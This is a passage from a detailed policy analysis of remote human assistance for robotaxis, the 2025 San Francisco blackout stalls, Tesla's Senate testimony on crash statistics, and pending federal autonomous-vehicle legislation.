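Congress has considered a stricter rule for commercial vehicles. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway bill. It covers automated commercial vehicles that operate across state lines, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). That title is misleading, since the vote was only in committee. The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for these vehicles to work from the United States or one of its territories, according to the bill text quoted in Hoodline's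 *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Remote assistants would also need a license to operate a commercial vehicle, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

The clause is aimed at heavy trucks and buses, and an ordinary robotaxi is too small to count as a commercial motor vehicle under the usual federal definition. The clause also wouldn't ensure shorter delays, because a company could put all its agents in Guam, a US territory about 6,100 miles from Los Angeles and nearly as far away as Manila. It makes much more sense as a way to keep these workers within reach of American law, which is the stronger argument for restricting their location.

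The rule might cost truck companies little. Aurora's agents are already in Texas and Pennsylvania. Bot Auto, a driverless-truck company in Houston, publicly promised to keep its remote assistants in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. It made the promise months after Markey's investigation drew attention to Waymo's overseas staff.

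The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on March 31 that he would soon introduce a separate bill for robotaxis. It would set standards for where remote agents work, how long data may take to reach them and what qualifications they need, along with reporting requirements. As of early December 2026, he doesn't appear to have introduced it.

Waymo doesn't appear to have announced any change to its Philippine operation. The figure of 70 agents dates from February, when the company had about 3,000 cars. Its fleet has since grown by roughly half. McNamara told Markey that Waymo would keep a mix of local and international agents as it expanded around the world.

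## How much do the cars depend on people?

How much the cars depend on people involves three separate questions: who is driving, how often a car requests help, and whether the service could run if nobody answered. A car can do all of its own driving and still need advice several times an hour. Even if requests are so rare that most passengers never notice them, the service could still jam up without people to answer them.

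Both sides have blurred the question of who is driving with the question of how often the car gets help. McNamara told Markey that the Waymo Driver is "fully autonomous", which describes who is driving but not how often people help. Markey's office replied that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but under SAE's definitions a car that gets advice every mile is still driving itself.

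### The figure that no company would give

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many sessions their remote staff held per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office reported in March 2026 that all seven declined to say how often their staff step in.

In reply, Aurora's Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility said that its rate changes too quickly for past results to be a guide, and that companies count differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Tesla skipped the question. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 percent by 2026. Its cars have evidently become better at getting around these obstacles on their own, but the total number of requests could have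 risen or fallen.

Waymo gave several reasons for refusing. McNamara said the company tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that better software has "materially reduced" the number per mile. He argued that the raw count isn't a useful measure because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. He also called the figures trade secrets that would reveal Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans to competitors.

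McNamara's point about the raw count is fair, because a car that sends a request as a precaution and then carries on doesn't depend on the reply. But Markey also asked about sessions that changed the car's plan, which would leave out those requests, and Waymo withheld that figure too. A falling rate also means little without a starting point, since it could have fallen from one request a mile to one every two miles, or from one every 100 miles to one every 200. The trade-secret argument is stronger for withholding a breakdown by city and type of request than for withholding one national average.

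Markey's case for disclosure is that the companies make bold claims about safety and autonomy, which the public can't judge without knowing how much help the cars get. People outside the company also need to know how often Waymo's cars act on an agent's answer to tell how much the agents' accuracy matters. Suppose that one such answer in 1,000 is wrong. At 4 million miles a week, the cars would act on 40 wrong answers a week if they acted on an answer once every 100 miles, but only one about every two and a half weeks if they did so once every 10,000 miles.

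### What 70 agents can handle

A newsletter passage reposted by Human Progress argues from Waymo's staffing that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the system must be handling most driving situations "without requesting human input".

The number of agents on duty does set a limit on how much help they can give. Over a week, they supply

70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 42 million agent-seconds

Waymo was providing 400,000 trips and driving 4 million miles a week, so the agents' combined working time came to about 106 seconds per trip, or 11 seconds per mile. A car averaging 15 mph, including stops, takes 240 seconds to cover a mile. Watching one car at a time, the agents could therefore see only about 4 percent of the driving. To see all of it, each would have to watch about 23 moving cars at once. Even at an average of 25 mph, the share would be only about 7 percent. The agents therefore could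 not have been supervising the cars continuously, let alone secretly driving them from an office.

An average of 106 seconds per trip doesn't show that requests are rare, because that is a lot of time if an interaction lasts only seconds, as McNamara says. The next table shows how far apart requests would be, on average, for different workloads and session lengths, none of which Waymo has published.

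| Share of time agents spend on requests | 10-second sessions | 30-second sessions | 60-second sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One every 9 miles | One every 28 miles | One every 57 miles |
| 25% | One every 4 miles | One every 11 miles | One every 23 miles |
| 50% | One every 2 miles | One every 6 miles | One every 11 miles |

The same 70 agents could be handling five requests on a typical ten-mile trip or one every six trips. The lighter workloads are probably closer to the truth, because a company that wants answers within seconds has to keep agents free for busy periods, and some of the 70 also spend time on collisions, towing and dirty cabins. But the table leaves out requests that the cars resolve before an agent opens them, so the cars could be sending requests more often than it suggests.

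The newsletter also ranks Waymo's one agent per 43 cars above the one per 20 that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported in early 2025. But a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean the cars need less help, because a company can also improve it by parking more of its fleet or letting its cars wait longer for an answer.

### The San Francisco power failure

The best public evidence of what happens when agents can't keep up comes from a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went out across the city.

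Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends an agent a request to confirm that it should proceed and waits for the reply, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, based on fire, police and emergency dispatch records. The timeline below combines the two filings.

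| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals are out, and Waymos cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | City |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
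| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about automated vehicles peak | City |

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos driving in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages, about two per car. The state defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. The total counts stops rather than cars, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, possibly after an agent had replied. In the rest, which the city put at up to 64, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car.

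Waymo warned that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, and that a long stop doesn't prove the car needed help. That is reasonable, but Waymo didn't say how long the stops lasted or how many happen on a normal Saturday, and either figure would have helped identify the ordinary ones. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. Calls to 911 rose only about 40 percent, so people being more willing to call probably doesn't explain the sevenfold increase.

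At a state conference three weeks later, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed then that its stoppage figures were confidential, but it voluntarily published them on January 30. It knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

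Emergency workers, like the cars, needed help from people at Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline had also failed them in June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes during an emergency brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo wrote in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Signals had been out for about five hours before the spike. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, who directs Waymo's work on driving behavior, told city supervisors in March that the length and scale of the blackout, combined with the cars' caution at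 fully dark signals, had caused the difficulty. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun set just before 5 p.m.

The day's total was probably manageable. If each of those 7,000 crossings had required 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes. The agents also had other cities to serve, and the stalled traffic would have produced other kinds of requests, but the timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than their number.

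Long delays build up if requests even slightly exceed what the agents can handle. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 168 arrive every minute, 20 percent more than that, the backlog grows by 28 a minute. A new request then waits two minutes after ten minutes of this, and 12 minutes after an hour.

Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays keep getting worse. He noticed that some stalled Waymos were blocking others, so it might matter which car gets an answer first. Answering the car at the back of a line doesn't help while the car in front is still waiting. Koopman similarly told Fortune that the failure was more in how Waymo managed its operation than in the cars' software.

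The cars may not have needed most of these answers. Waymo said they can confidently recognize dark traffic signals in most situations, and that it added the confirmation checks as a precaution when the service was much smaller. If so, the cars depended on people partly because Waymo had programmed them to ask for confirmation and wait, which makes the problem easier to fix.

Waymo's plan for a lost connection is for the car to pull over somewhere safe. The blackout also exposed a gap in that plan, because in San Francisco the connection worked but the answers came late, and some cars stayed at the intersection. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would is arguably Level 3, since it relies on someone else to get it out of trouble. SAE accepts such a stop at Level 4, so he wants a stricter definition of a minimal risk condition.

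Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes are sensible, but fewer requests also give agents fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes. Whether the changes are worthwhile depends on how often agents had corrected the cars, another figure Waymo hasn't published.

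### Could the service run without them?

Even if the cars rarely needed advice, the service would still depend on the people who give it. Suppose that only one trip in 1,000 reaches a point where the car can't continue without help. At 400,000 trips a week, about 57 cars a day would be stuck without that advice until someone came to move them. A passenger could take hundreds of rides without being in one of those cars.

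In later mass stoppages, the cars depended on people in other ways. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The large number of people who drove into the city also contributed to the traffic, according to Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, wrote the letter blaming Waymo for key obstructions.

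On November 18, several Waymos caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded San Francisco streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Some cars still got stuck, but this was an improvement on the previous December, when Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after the surge in requests began.

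Neither event tested the fix for dark signals, and neither is known to have involved a backlog of requests. An agent can't do much for a car with a dead battery or one facing a flooded road. Such a car needs a tow truck, or a manager to take it off the road before it gets stuck. Human taxi drivers get stuck in traffic and floods too, but they can usually back up, talk to a police officer or push the car aside without waiting for a central team that hundreds of other cars may need at the same time.

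Mayor Daniel Lurie responded to the July gridlock by asking California for statewide standards on how robotaxis operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that he later also backed a bill in Congress.

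### What to measure

No single number can answer all of these questions, but a few together would come close.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Requests per mile, by type | How often the cars ask |
| Share of requests in which the answer changes the car's plan | How often the advice matters |
| Share of those answers that are wrong | How much risk the agents add |
| Time stopped while waiting, including the longest waits | What a late answer costs other road users |
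| Retrievals per million miles | How often advice isn't enough |

The companies should report waiting times for the busiest hour as well as for the year, because averages would hide the worst days. Requests per mile would be misleading without the crash and violation rates, because a company could lower the figure by programming its cars to guess instead of requesting help.

Waymo already gives the state some of this data in quarterly reports on stoppages, but it claims the reports are confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to make the number, duration and location of the stoppages public. Waymo objects that a long stop doesn't prove a car needed help. That is a good reason to have experts review a sample of stops, but not to withhold all the data, particularly from the city whose firefighters have to move the cars.

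The city also wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans, on the road where necessary. Waymo could use such a drill to find out how long its service can run without remote help. It could stop answering requests from 50 empty cars in one neighborhood early on a Sunday morning, with staff waiting nearby, and count how many were stuck after an hour.

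## What Tesla told the committee

All the crash figures Lars Moravy gave the senators came from Tesla cars with a person in the driver's seat, while Peña's came from Waymo cars with nobody there. Because of that difference, the figures can't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's, even though Tesla's numbers look better side by side.

### The seven-fold improvement

Moravy (2026) wrote in *Testimony of Lars Moravy* that Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travel 5.1 million miles on average before a major collision and 1.5 million before a minor one. He gave US averages of 699,000 and 229,000 miles and called the difference a "seven-fold improvement". He included no mileage or crash count for Tesla's robotaxis, but predicted that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further these compelling safety statistics".

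That prediction doesn't follow, because the supervised figure measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99 out of 100. The supervised cars would then have one every 5 million miles, almost exactly Tesla's figure. The real software may be far better than in this example, but the supervised rate can't show whether it is.

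Drivers seem to prevent some crashes. In a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished, two former Tesla employees described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the clips, and workers who review problem footage can't say how common the problems are.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of crash. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or similar single-use restraint deploys. For the US average, it used a federal database of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which it said was the closest match to its own definition. But many towed cars never deployed an airbag, and the database records which ones did. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. This reduced the ten-fold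 advantage Tesla was then claiming for FSD and its older Autopilot system combined to about three-fold. If the same correction applies to Moravy's seven-fold figure, it falls to a little over two-fold.

Tesla had no matching national count of minor collisions, so it estimated the figure from the national major-collision average. It assumed that the ratio of minor to major collisions is the same nationally as in manually driven Teslas. Any error in the major-collision average therefore also affects the minor-collision figure.

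Vehicle age also affects the comparison. The average Tesla is about 4 years old and the average US vehicle is nearly 13, so many of the human-driven cars lack automatic emergency braking and other recent safety features.

Tesla says the most direct and statistically valid comparison is within its own fleet, but that comparison favors FSD much less. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features travel 2.3 million miles between major collisions, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*, so Teslas using FSD travel about 2.2 times as far. In *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, Tesla reported 40 percent fewer major collisions on local streets, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 69 percent fewer on arterial roads. Moravy gave the senators none of these comparisons.

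He cited a discount from the insurer Lemonade as "independent validation". Lemonade takes about half off its per-mile rate when FSD is on, which is in line with a two-fold difference in risk, not a seven-fold one.

Even the two-fold difference might not come from the software, because drivers choose when to use it. Suppose that any car has one major collision per 10 million miles on easy stretches and one per 2 million on hard ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 90 percent of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, FSD will average 7.1 million miles between collisions and manual driving 3.3 million. FSD would look about twice as safe even though it made no difference. Tesla acknowledges in its European filing that it didn't control for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the driving, and that its results are associations and don't prove cause.

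In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman raises two more problems. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla may never receive a report. Koopman writes that "we can conclude nothing useful" from the figures. That is slightly too harsh, since if FSD made crashes many times more common, the increase would probably show up even in these data. But the data can't establish that turning FSD on makes a Tesla safer.

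### Beside Waymo's figures

| | Moravy's major-collision figure | Peña's airbag figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed advantage | Seven-fold | Five-fold |
| Who was driving | Software, with a person supervising | Software alone |
| Roads | All kinds across North America, mostly highways | Surface streets in a few cities |
| Company's crashes | Airbag or similar restraint deployed | Airbag deployed |
| Human drivers' crashes | A vehicle needed a tow | Airbag deployed |
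| Human drivers' vehicles | All ages and types, nationwide | Passenger vehicles in the same areas |
| Data open to outsiders | Totals only | Individual crashes and mileage by city |

An analyst with Tesla's raw data could correct for the roads, the crash types and the age of the cars, but correcting for the supervising driver would require knowing how often drivers prevented a crash. Until that is known, the figures for Tesla's supervised cars can't be ranked against Waymo's.

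Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims. Their letter also proposed that companies report their mileage and the method behind any public safety statistic (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter (Kirkham, 2026, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*). When Reuters asked about Tesla's statistics a few weeks earlier, the agency referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

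### The robotaxis in Austin

The most direct evidence about driverless Teslas was limited and hard to interpret. Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a kill switch. Tesla started removing monitors on January 22, 2026, 13 days before the hearing, so nearly all of the robotaxis' record also came from cars under human supervision.

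Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists nine crashes from July through November that Tesla had reported by the time Moravy testified, including collisions with a cyclist and an animal. Two weeks later, newly released federal data brought the total to 14. Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. TechSpot compared a similar rate with that of human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 miles after an adjustment for unreported crashes.

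This comparison is as unfair to Tesla as it would be to Waymo, because it compares a count that includes every minor bump with a count of police-reported crashes. Tesla's rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, not far above the rates for Uber drivers and driverless Waymos in the early San Francisco study. Because Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29. The record therefore didn't show that the service was unusually dangerous, but it didn't support a seven-fold advantage either.

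Tesla had removed the written accounts of the crashes from the public reports as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't tell much about them, including whether a robotaxi had hit a truck or been hit by one. A later release included the accounts of all 17 crashes reported by then, according to Samaa TV. In one crash, in July 2025, a remote operator drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence. In another, a pickup rolled into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, according to Asianet Newsable.

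The total has since grown quickly, to 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data by November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Cars with no monitor had 24 of those crashes over nearly 2 million miles through September, or about 12 per million miles, which is lower than the early rate with monitors. Driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage figures, this could reflect a growing fleet.

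Injuries are a better measure. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a possible second, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. At the police-reported rate behind Waymo's Austin benchmark, average drivers would have had about four injury crashes over 2 million miles. Tesla may be doing better than that, but one or two crashes are too few to tell, and its cars may not use the same streets as those drivers.

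On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes four crashes of the driverless version in Austin and four of a version with controls and a human supervisor. A month after the launch, federal regulators were asking whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). As with Waymo and school buses, a low crash count wouldn't show whether the taxis break the law.

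### Cameras and controls

Waymos use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while Teslas rely on cameras. Senator Luján asked Moravy why Tesla had limited its backup systems by removing radar. Molla reports in *Tesla falls after senators voice skepticism about FSD and lack of lidar* that Moravy rejected the premise. A Tesla has nine cameras, each wired separately to the central computer. Moravy also said that people designed roads for "pure vision".

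Separate wiring helps if one camera breaks, but not if the same conditions blind several at once. Suppose two cameras cover the same stretch of road and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a trip. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in a million. If low sun also dazzles both on one trip in 10,000, the car will lose its view about 100 times as often. A different kind of sensor is useful because it has different weaknesses. As of May 2026, NHTSA was investigating at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed in conditions such as fog or glare.

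People do drive by sight, as Moravy said, but they also crash in fog. Extra sensors don't guarantee good decisions either, since some Waymos entered closed freeway lanes despite having them. The best test of Tesla's choice to rely on cameras would be its crash rates in poor visibility, which Tesla doesn't publish.

Moravy told Senator Kim that the controls for "go, stop, steer" are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Two people must also approve new software with separate keys, according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. The two-key rule is a sensible defense against a single rogue employee. But the claim about outside access can't be literally true of the robotaxis, because Tesla's remote operators can drive them and had crashed two before he spoke. He may have meant that an intruder can't get in, but that depends on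 how well Tesla protects the operators' connection, which he didn't discuss.

Moravy also said that nobody had ever taken control of a Tesla. Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had done so in 2016, when they remotely applied the brakes of a moving Model S. They reported the flaw to Tesla, which fixed it.

### One word in parentheses

Tesla calls its Level 2 system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and its Level 4 robotaxi software Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised). Only the word in parentheses indicates whether an owner must watch the road. Markey attacked the Full Self-Driving name and objected that owners can turn on the supervised system anywhere. Moravy confirmed that it is available on all public roads.

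Moravy's testimony blurred the distinction between supervised and autonomous driving. He used the supervised system's record to show what "automated driving systems" can do, and wrote that Lemonade had found lower risk during "autonomous operation". Neither term fits a Level 2 system. Tesla does include "supervised" in the system's name, and its website tells drivers to stay attentive. Markey and Blumenthal noted in their letter that a California judge had ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive.

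Tesla's executives have also sent mixed messages about texting while driving. Moravy warned the senators that reading a text at 55 mph is like driving the length of a football field with your eyes closed. Three months earlier, chief executive Elon Musk had told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD. Tesla hadn't allowed it by late May 2026.

Luján said he had evidence that Tesla salespeople were teaching buyers to defeat the hands-on-wheel check with weights from Amazon. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Moravy answered concerns about attention by saying the cars monitor drivers' eyes and hands. Drivers who get around those checks remove the human supervision that produced Tesla's safety figures.

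### What Tesla asked for

Moravy wanted Congress to modernize the federal vehicle standards and to have the Transportation Department set national rules for autonomous vehicles. He told Cruz that a patchwork of state rules makes it hard to plan production of a car built to drive itself. Unlike Peña and Farrah, he didn't call for a mandatory safety case in his prepared testimony.

Moravy offered the Federal Aviation Administration as a model and credited its creation in 1958 with helping American companies lead the world in aviation. The model is an awkward one for Tesla because the FAA approves an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and Moravy proposed nothing similar for cars.

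Tesla later launched the Cybercab without waiting for Congress. It certified that the car met every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day the service began, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### Who pays for a software error?

Moravy promised Senator Moreno that if a software error occurred in its "autonomous driving system", Tesla would take liability "much in the same way that a driver takes liability". How much this promise is worth depends on who was driving and on who has to prove the error.

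Moravy's answer matters most after a crash in a driverless robotaxi, but it leaves unclear whether the victim would have to prove a software error. If a person runs a red light and hits someone, the victim has to show careless driving but doesn't have to explain why the driver made the mistake. If Tesla accepts the same responsibility, showing that the car ran the light should be enough. But if the victim first has to prove a software error, the case will require experts and access to Tesla's records, and most people with minor injuries couldn't afford that.

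Some robotaxi crashes involve no software error. Motorhead found five in which a remote operator was driving. An employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's careless driving, so Tesla would probably have to pay in those cases anyway. Liability is less clear in the Dallas pothole case. Perhaps the software should have slowed the car down, or perhaps it drove as a reasonable person would, in which case a human driver might not be liable either.

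Tesla's promise to accept liability doesn't seem to apply when an owner is supervising FSD. Tesla said in its European filing that the driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising the road and intervening, and it has often cited its warnings to drivers when sued. Koopman cites a federal estimate of about 2.9 million US vehicles equipped for FSD, whereas city officials counted about 50 robotaxis in Austin in the spring of 2026. Moravy used the supervised cars' record to promote autonomy, but his promise covered only a small robotaxi fleet that had contributed nothing to that record.

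Courts don't always hold the owner solely responsible. In 2025, a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The jurors assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla appealed. It has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms, the kind of secrecy Smith criticized at the hearing. So Tesla can owe a lot of money for a crash even when the driver is responsible under its own rules, but the injured person may have to fight for years to get it.

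Moravy's promise doesn't help a victim's family until somebody has established that the software was at fault, and the cause of a crash can be disputed. In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a Texas house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, according to Newsday's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). In a crash like that, the software might have accelerated, or the driver might have pressed the pedal or taken over too late to correct the software's mistake.

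Tesla usually holds much of the evidence. Koopman writes that in the Florida case, the company claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent. Tesla could make its promise far more useful by agreeing to give injured people the video and a record of who or what was operating the steering and pedals, without requiring a court order. It could also agree to pay when a driverless car drives carelessly, without requiring injured people to find the faulty code.

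## What a national framework would do

Moravy, Peña and Farrah all asked Congress for national rules. The main bill to create them is the House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the day after the hearing. It would give companies new federal duties and take some powers away from the states. The case for the new duties is much stronger than the case for taking powers from the states, and Congress could do one without the other.

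### What is missing

NHTSA can seek a recall after a robotaxi passes school buses, but no federal rule made the company show beforehand that its car would stop for them. The equipment standards are detailed, but they were written for cars with human drivers. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) singles out the requirements for hand-operated controls and for certain indicators and warning lights, which are useful only to a person driving from inside the car.

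A company that leaves out the steering wheel can try to certify the car anyway, wait for NHTSA to rewrite the standards, or ask for an exemption. NHTSA can exempt only 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. At that rate, a manufacturer would need nearly two years to match Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars. The cap hasn't limited Waymo so far, because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals.

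State laws also differ, though the 26 states with deployment laws have more in common than the word "patchwork" suggests. Farrah writes that many of these laws authorize Level 4 and 5 vehicles, require them to obey traffic rules, and cover insurance and dealings with the police. The larger difference is between these states and those that still require a driver in the car.

### Request one: a safety case

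Waymo's first request was for a mandatory safety case. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company would have to develop a safety case for an automated driving system before selling it, importing it or putting it into commerce. The company would have to describe its hazard analysis and its criteria for judging the system's performance, and explain how the system obeys local traffic law and responds to school buses and emergency workers.

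Requiring a safety case would change little at Waymo, which already has one. It would matter more for a new company that has none. NHTSA can already demand documents from a manufacturer, and the bill would make sure that a safety case exists to be demanded. But the company would not need NHTSA's approval before putting its cars on the road.

Three days after Latta introduced the bill, Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who chairs a House subcommittee, had a replacement text ready. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) adds that a safety case "may include" the company's procedures for assessing software updates before release, monitoring cars in use, and learning from incidents.

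Updates and monitoring should be the mandatory parts of a safety case. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after a software update, and they kept doing so after the company installed a fix. A safety case that left out updates and monitoring could satisfy the Bilirakis text and still miss both problems.

Both texts would have NHTSA issue a standard by September 30, 2027, that requires a safety case for each "ADS version". That could meet Smith's demand for a document that companies keep up to date, but neither text defines "version". Waymo's August 2025 software would have needed its own safety case if every release that changes how the car drives is a new version, but not if only a new generation of the system counts.

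### Request two: a national data repository

Waymo also wants one federal database of crashes and miles driven. The mileage would be the most useful part, because outsiders now have to rely on Waymo's own figures. Under the House bill, each company would report its miles every quarter, including those driven in paid service.

A national mileage total would be of limited use for judging safety, because some cities have far more crashes per mile than others. Suppose a company reports 20 million miles, all of them in San Francisco and Phoenix. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 110 injury crashes if three-quarters of those miles were in San Francisco, but only about 63 if three-quarters were in Phoenix. The company's record could look good or bad depending on how many miles it drove in each city, which the bill doesn't require it to report. The mileage reports would also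 end after five years, although the Bilirakis text lets the Transportation Department extend them for two more.

Companies would have to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an airbag, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or required a tow. The Bilirakis text adds crashes with a police report. Leaving out many trivial bumps would make the data easier to interpret, but some minor injuries would also go unreported.

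The reports could also arrive later. Waymo filed its report five days after its car hit the girl in Santa Monica. Under the House bill, it would have had at least 30 days, until at least February 22, after the Senate hearing. The new system would replace NHTSA's standing order for automated vehicles, so the order's shorter deadline would no longer apply.

The public would see the data, except for anything protected as confidential business information. Tesla withheld its crash descriptions on those grounds, and companies could keep doing so under the bill. Farrah wants "strict" protection for such information and a minimum damage threshold for reporting.

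Neither text requires a company to report a violation that causes no crash. The repository would therefore omit most of the school-bus and freeway incidents that led to Waymo's recalls. It also wouldn't include the long stops that blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout.

### Request three: equipment standards without manual controls

Peña asked Congress to remove the requirements for steering wheels and pedals in vehicles built only for automated driving. The House bill would do this, but a car that carries passengers must let someone inside tell it to come to a safe stop, and then let that person get out.

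That is a reasonable trade for passengers, who can't be expected to drive a robotaxi anyway. Firefighters, who had to move a Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, may lose more. Smith told senators that emergency workers should be able to operate these cars directly, with appropriate safeguards. He warned that the bill could stop NHTSA from requiring even basic controls for moving a disabled car, and he wasn't sure a city or state could require them instead.

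Congress could solve this by letting NHTSA require a control that emergency workers can use to move a car at low speed. Companies would have to protect it from thieves and vandals, but without it, emergency workers would have to wait for the owner to move a car blocking a fire station.

The bill would leave the exemption cap unchanged but make it matter less, because a car would no longer need an exemption just because it lacks a steering wheel. AlgeriaTech reports that a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year, about 20 times the size of Waymo's fleet, and lengthen exemptions to five years. Such a large increase would be risky without evidence about the particular vehicles, since each exemption lets a company depart from a safety standard.

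Two other changes would loosen the existing rules:

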